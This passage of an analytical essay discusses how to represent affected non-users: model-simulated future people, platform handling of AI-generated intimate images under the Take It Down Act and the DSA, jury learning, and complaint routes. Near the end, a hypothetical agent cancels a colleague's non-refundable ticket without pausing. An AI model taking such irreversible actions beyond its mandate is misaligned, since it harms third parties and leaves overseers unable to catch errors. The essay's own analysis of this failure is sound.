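Here the model would be useful for raising points, since it identified two real worries that the officer missed, and someone could quickly dismiss the four false ones. Its prediction is much less accurate than the town average. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so chance can't explain an error of 25. A vote based on the model's prediction would have gone the right way, because most of the group does want slower robots, but the prediction would have made a divided group look almost unanimous.

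The town should also compare the results from the ten versions of the instructions. If support for slower robots ranges from 45% to 90% across them, whoever writes the instructions is effectively choosing the answer.

### When there is no answer to check

Passing this test would be a good reason to trust the model to speak for similar living groups, but a much weaker reason to trust it to speak for future people. A model has probably learned from articles, complaints and forum posts that wheelchair users have written about blocked pavements, but it has no writing by the people of 2060 to learn from.

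A closer test would use a model trained only on text from before, say, 2005. Researchers could ask it to speak for the residents of 2025 and compare its answers with what those residents say. Most current models are unsuitable for this test because their training data already includes the answers. It is also unclear what period they represent. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compared models trained on text up to 2024–2025 with a survey from 2019, notes that the models may reflect one era or a blend of several.

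Even a model that passed would have predicted only one 20-year period, and it might fail in a period with a worse drought or a new way of making fresh water. The decision can also change what people want. If the board empties the aquifer, the residents of 2060 may grow up with expensive piped water and see nothing wrong with it. A model that correctly predicted their contentment would be an accurate delegate but a poor trustee, because they would still have been better off with working wells.

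Byskov and Hyams judge a representative by whether future people would accept that person as speaking for them. Asking a simulated future person wouldn't help, because a model can generate the acceptance as easily as it generates the representative's statements. Simulated people may also be too easy to please. When Anthis and colleagues had agents draft policies in 1,000 discussions, the simulated clients were so readily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. To get any lasting disagreement, the researchers had to have the agents divide a budget instead.

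The water board can still use a model for claims that somebody else can check. For example, a hydrologist can use measurements of the aquifer to test a prediction that deeper wells would leave the neighbours' 40-metre wells dry by 2045. But nobody can check a claim that the people of 2060 would gladly accept the dry wells in exchange for cheaper food today, so the board should leave that claim out of its decision.

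## Giving non-users a way to object and obtain a remedy

Most of the people a controller affects are alive today. Unlike future generations, many of them could object for themselves if they had somewhere to send an objection and someone had to answer it. Online platforms have more practice handling objections than road or electricity authorities, because they constantly get complaints about posts, including posts that harm people who don't use the platform.

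### What a platform learns from its users

A platform's ranking system is a controller that divides users' attention among posts. It predicts how people will react to each post, then favours the posts with the highest scores. A very simple score might be

clicks − 100 × reports,

so that one report cancels a hundred clicks. Suppose someone posts a fake nude image of a real woman. Among 10,000 ordinary users, 300 would click on it and 40 would report it, which gives a score of −3,700. Among 10,000 users who like such images, 800 would click and only 2 would report it, for a score of 600. A system that learns who likes what will show the image to the second group, and will get few reports as a result. The woman may have no account and never see the post. If she does find it and report it, the score falls from 600 to 500.

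Reports also help platforms decide which posts to remove. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) describes how platforms use a mix of automated tools and human reviewers to check reported posts, and can then remove the post or ban the account. Reviewers can't read every report, so software often selects which ones they see. A platform can train that software on the reviewers' decisions and the results of appeals.

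This training can be lopsided. Users often find out when a platform removes their post, but nobody tells the person in a picture that the platform has left it up. Suppose the software wrongly removes 100 posts and wrongly leaves up another 100. If 50 of the posters appeal but only 5 of the people depicted do, the platform will collect ten times as many corrections for wrongful removals as for posts wrongly left up. Software that learns from these corrections will tend to leave more posts up.

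To give the woman a remedy, the platform has to treat her report as a claim it must answer, no matter how many people enjoyed the image.

### Victims who don't report

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about posts. The Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) deals with two fake nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one.

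Meta's specialists had already removed a copy of the American image and added it to a bank of banned images, which stores each image as a string of data called a hash. When another user posted the same image, Meta's system matched it to the stored hash and removed it automatically.

An Instagram user reported the Indian image, worried that teenagers could see such pictures. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board took the case, and didn't add it to the bank until the Board asked why it wasn't there.

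Meta said it had relied on press reports to decide that the American image needed banking, and there had been none about the Indian one. The Oversight Board pointed out that many victims aren't in the public eye. They have to either put up with the images or search for and report every copy, which can be traumatic in itself.

A later case shows how this affects someone who isn't on the platform. In the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, an Instagram user posted a short video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged the post the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, and two users then reported it, but no human reviewed the flag or the reports. One of the users who reported it told the Board that the video was an AI-generated impersonation of a friend, who had already closed her account.

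Meta left the video up for adults. It told the Board that it had no indication that the video showed "a real person", because the woman in it hadn't reported it. If she had, Meta would have removed the video. The lack of a report was very weak evidence that she wasn't real, since a real woman without an account would also be unlikely to report the post. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video.

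Meta doesn't generally accept a friend's report on behalf of the person depicted because it can't reliably check whether the friend speaks for them. Someone could falsely claim that an image shared by consenting adults was abusive. The Oversight Board proposed letting users name "connected accounts", such as relatives or friends, that could report on their behalf. This would address much of Meta's concern, but it would do little for people who have no account. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to consider reports from any user who recognises a depicted person who has no account.

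The Board also considered software that would search for a person's face, but rejected it because of privacy risks and the danger of bias. To find non-users, the platform would have to hold data about the faces of people who had never joined.

### A journalist with contacts at Meta

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. According to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the five posts in the case were made between December 2024 and July 2025.

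The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who passed the complaint to internal teams. After the first review, Meta removed a different post, which had insulted her. Meta identified the threats and permanently disabled the account only after a second review. The Oversight Board agreed with the ban but found that Meta had exposed her to "intolerable risk for a prolonged period". It concluded that someone without her contacts would have had no recourse.

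The Board also considered the delay unfair to the man who ran the account. If Meta had acted on each violation sooner, he might have had more chances to change his behaviour before losing the account.

The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case. Most came from people complaining that Meta had banned them without a good reason or a proper appeal. Some wrote that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child abuse material. People who lost their accounts had the most reason to write, so the comments don't measure how often Meta makes such mistakes, but they do show why a faster route for targets needs a decent appeal for the accused. The Board recommends letting users give written reasons, and warns against running an appeal through the same automated process that made the original decision.

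### Removal within 48 hours

Under the US Take It Down Act, people shown in intimate images shared without their consent, including fakes made with AI, have a right that doesn't depend on whom they know. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has enforced the Act's rules for platforms since 19 May 2026.

The person in the image can ask for its removal, or authorise someone else to ask. The request needs a signature and, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), enough information to find the image, a brief statement of the person's good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A platform that breaks these rules may face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

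Nothing in this list requires an account. National Law Review's *FTC’s TAKE IT DOWN Act Stakeholder Letter Signals Heightened Compliance Priority* (2026) reports that the FTC sent platforms a letter urging them to make requests easy for people without an account. The letter also suggested numbering each request so that people can track it. This is sensible advice, because people who never joined a platform can't use a report button that requires logging in.

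The right is narrow. The Act wouldn't have helped the journalist, because a bullseye isn't an intimate image. It probably wouldn't cover the woman in the tight dress either, since its definition concerns nudity and sexual acts. Orrick notes that it is unclear what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find copies. A cropped version may not count as identical, and someone with an AI tool can make a new fake in minutes. The government also collects the penalty, so the person depicted gets the image removed but receives none of that money.

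The FTC encourages platforms to share hashes so that images don't reappear elsewhere. The Record reports that the agency recommends StopNCII.org, a nonprofit, for images of adults. If platforms follow this advice, a victim's request to one could help block the same image on others the victim has never heard of.

### What enforcement has shown so far

The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn photographs of clothed people into nude images, because the companies appeared to have no process for requesting removal. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, which campaigned for the law, announces the first seizures of web domains under it. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told people where to complain if a platform hadn't acted after 48 hours.

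These actions show that the government is using the law, but not whether victims are getting images removed. Harlan, Jo and Crockett point out in *Mapping the Burden* that the Act doesn't require platforms to cover such images in their transparency reports. A useful report would give the number of requests, the share from people without accounts, the time to removal, and the number of mistaken removals. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a platform gets few requests because it has few abusive images or because it hides its request form.

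Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on seven services, including Instagram, TikTok, X and Google Search. They found the process burdensome and unclear, and most services left a reported image visible instead of removing it as a precaution. They also criticise services for hiding an image only from the person who reported it. That may be enough for a user who finds a post unpleasant, but the person in the image is harmed when other people see it.

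### Any person may notify

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets anyone notify a platform of content they believe is illegal, even if they don't appear in the content or use the platform.

| | Take It Down Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Intimate images shared without consent | Anything illegal under EU or national law |
| Who can ask | The person depicted, or someone they authorise | Anyone |
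| Deadline | 48 hours | "Timely", with no set number of hours |
| If the platform refuses | Complain to the FTC | Appeal to the platform, then to an outside dispute body |
| If the platform removes a post | No appeal process for the poster | The poster gets reasons and can appeal |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | 6% of the company's yearly worldwide turnover |

Under the European law, the friend of the woman in the video could have filed a notice without proving that the woman had authorised the notice. A journalist facing a death threat could also file one, and could challenge a refusal without knowing anyone at the company. But the platform still has to judge whether the content is illegal, which is hard if the notice contains little evidence about consent. The American deadline is better for someone whose image is spreading quickly.

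The European law also creates trusted flaggers. These are organisations, such as a helpline for victims of abuse, that a national regulator has approved for their expertise and their independence from platforms. Platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers. A trusted flagger can look for harmful posts on behalf of people who have no account, can't bear to search for the images, or don't know the images exist.

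Like other advocates, a trusted flagger has limited staff and chooses which problems to look for, so notices from a group that no flagger covers wait in the ordinary queue. The regulator can withdraw a flagger's status if it sends too many poor notices. Flaggers must also publish yearly reports, which a regulator could use to see which groups no flagger covers.

### False complaints and missing readers

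Making it easy to remove harmful posts also makes it easy to remove harmless ones. Harlan and colleagues report that even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, has criticised the Take It Down Act. It worries that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints, and that it protects platforms from claims over content they remove in good faith.

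The penalties encourage platforms to remove too much. Suppose a platform thinks there is only a 1% chance that a request is valid. If the FTC penalised every wrongful refusal in full, refusing would cost the platform an average of

1% × $53,088 = $531.

Even if the FTC penalised only one wrongful refusal in a hundred, the average cost would be about $5, which is probably more than the platform earns from the post, so a platform that cared only about money would remove almost anything on request.

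People can usually tell when their own post has been removed, but its potential readers usually can't. If a politician gets a genuine but embarrassing photograph removed by claiming that it is an intimate fake, 50,000 people who would have seen it may never know it existed. They are also affected parties without input, and a complaint form can't help them if they don't know that anything was removed. The Oversight Board's examples of excessive removal include Meta's treatment of posts about breast cancer symptoms.

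Organised groups can also use reports to silence people. Zhang and colleagues cite research on the Chinese platform Weibo, where celebrities' fans coordinated mass reports of posts that criticised their idols. One defence is to ignore the number of reports once a reviewer has the post, so that 500 copies of the same complaint count no more than one. European platforms must also suspend people who frequently send clearly unfounded notices, after warning them.

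Whether a platform should hide a post while it reviews a complaint depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Hiding a consensual nude photograph for two days does the poster little harm, but leaving an abusive one up for that long may do permanent damage. It therefore makes sense to hide intimate images first and review them afterwards. A news report on the eve of an election should normally stay up until somebody has checked it, because a two-day delay would be too long. In both cases, the poster should be able to reply, and the platform should promptly restore any hidden post if the complaint was wrong.

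### Choosing whose judgment the software follows

A notice can correct a decision about one post, but a platform's software makes millions of decisions that nobody challenges. The software learns from sample posts that people have labeled, for example as "toxic" or "not toxic". When those people disagree, designers often use the majority's label. This can exclude the judgment of a small group even when the posts attack that group.

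Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the designer choose whose judgment counts.

1. A model learns to predict how each individual labeller would rate any post, from the text, the person's past ratings and details such as gender and race.
2. The designer decides the make-up of a jury. For example, 8 of its 12 members could be women.
3. The system picks labellers who fit, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It repeats this with other jurors, so that the result doesn't depend on who happened to be picked.

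Suppose women would give a post about a female journalist an average toxicity rating of 3 out of 4, and men would give it 1. The platform removes posts that score above 2. A jury with 2 women and 10 men gives

(2 × 3 + 10 × 1) / 12 = 1.33,

so the post stays up. A jury with 8 women and 4 men gives 2.33, and the post comes down. When online moderators chose their own juries, they picked diverse ones, and this changed 14% of the software's decisions.

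A majority vote also gives some people more influence than others, and the method makes that choice visible. But it doesn't determine which jury the designer should choose. A platform could pick jurors who tolerate threats, or ones who find all criticism toxic.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a model that predicts which group a post targets and how members of that group would rate it, so the designer doesn't have to choose a separate jury for each kind of post. However, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, found that adding labellers' demographic information didn't significantly improve predictions of their individual ratings. Simulated jurors may therefore fail in the same way as simulated survey respondents, by replacing individuals with an average for their group.

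Jury learning also can't establish facts that aren't in the post. Twelve women might all find the video of the woman in the tight dress harmless, because nothing in it shows that someone made it without her consent. Only she, or somebody who knows her, can tell the platform this, so the platform needs a complaints process even if its jury is excellent.

### Objecting to what an AI agent did

AI agents make it harder for non-users to know whom to complain to. Assistants can affect non-users in many ways, and an agent can also act on a non-user's bookings, files or accounts without anyone approving each step.

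*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about such systems and recorded which safeguards each one clearly described. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation and governance frameworks.

| Feature | Documents that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Records of what it does | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
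| A check before an important action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Only one document included a clear route to challenge. It came from general work on designing contestable AI and didn't describe a running agent. Another 28 documents mentioned something related without explaining it fully.

More than one of the 63 agents may have a complaints process. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical detail, one person did the main coding, and companies may have procedures they don't publish. There is also little reason for a paper about how well an agent writes software to describe a complaints process. But affected people can't use a procedure that nobody has told them about, so the lack of public information is itself a problem.

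Suppose a manager asks an agent to rearrange a team's travel, and it cancels a colleague's non-refundable ticket. The agent's log may record every step, but the colleague can't see it and may not know an agent was involved. The airline will probably refer her to whoever made the booking. The manager may have seen only a message that the task was complete.

Shi and DiFranzo suggest tracing one action from the permission behind it to any possible repair. In this example, the agent should have paused before cancelling, because the airline won't refund the ticket. The colleague should have received a message identifying the action, the organisation responsible, the authority the agent claimed, and a way to get the action corrected. She doesn't need the full log, which might contain other people's private information. Since nobody can restore the ticket, the remedy would have to be a new ticket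 or compensation.

The organisation that runs the agent should handle the complaint, because the manager might prefer to ignore it. As well as refunding the colleague, the organisation should check whether the agent could make the same mistake for other travellers, so that they don't have to complain too.

### A checklist for complaints

The same five requirements apply to a social platform, an agent and the company that wants to run delivery robots on a town's pavements.

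| Requirement | Question for the operator | Example for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | How do people learn what affected them and who runs it? | The operator's name and a number on every robot |
| Access without an account | Can people complain without using the service? | A phone line and a web form open to anyone |
| Deadline | When must the operator act, and what happens until then? | Free a blocked pavement within minutes, and answer within a week |
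| Review | Who looks again if either side disputes the answer? | A person outside the team that plans the routes |
| Effect on later decisions | Does one justified complaint protect other people? | Every robot avoids that pavement |

The last requirement is the easiest to forget. If a wheelchair user has to complain each time a robot blocks the same pavement, she is in the same position as a victim who has to report every copy of an image.

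Even a good complaints process works only after something has gone wrong. If a robot knocks over a blind pedestrian and breaks their hip, an apology within a week doesn't undo the injury, so the company still needs to limit the robot's speed near people.

Complaints also underrepresent people who are less able to make them. Suppose the robots seriously inconvenience 100 office workers and 400 residents of a care home. If 30% of the office workers and 2% of the residents complain, the company will get 30 complaints from the office workers and 8 from the residents. If it deals with the most common complaint first, it will start with the smaller group. Infants and future residents won't complain at all. The company should therefore also check a random sample of journeys that nobody complained about, including some past the care home.
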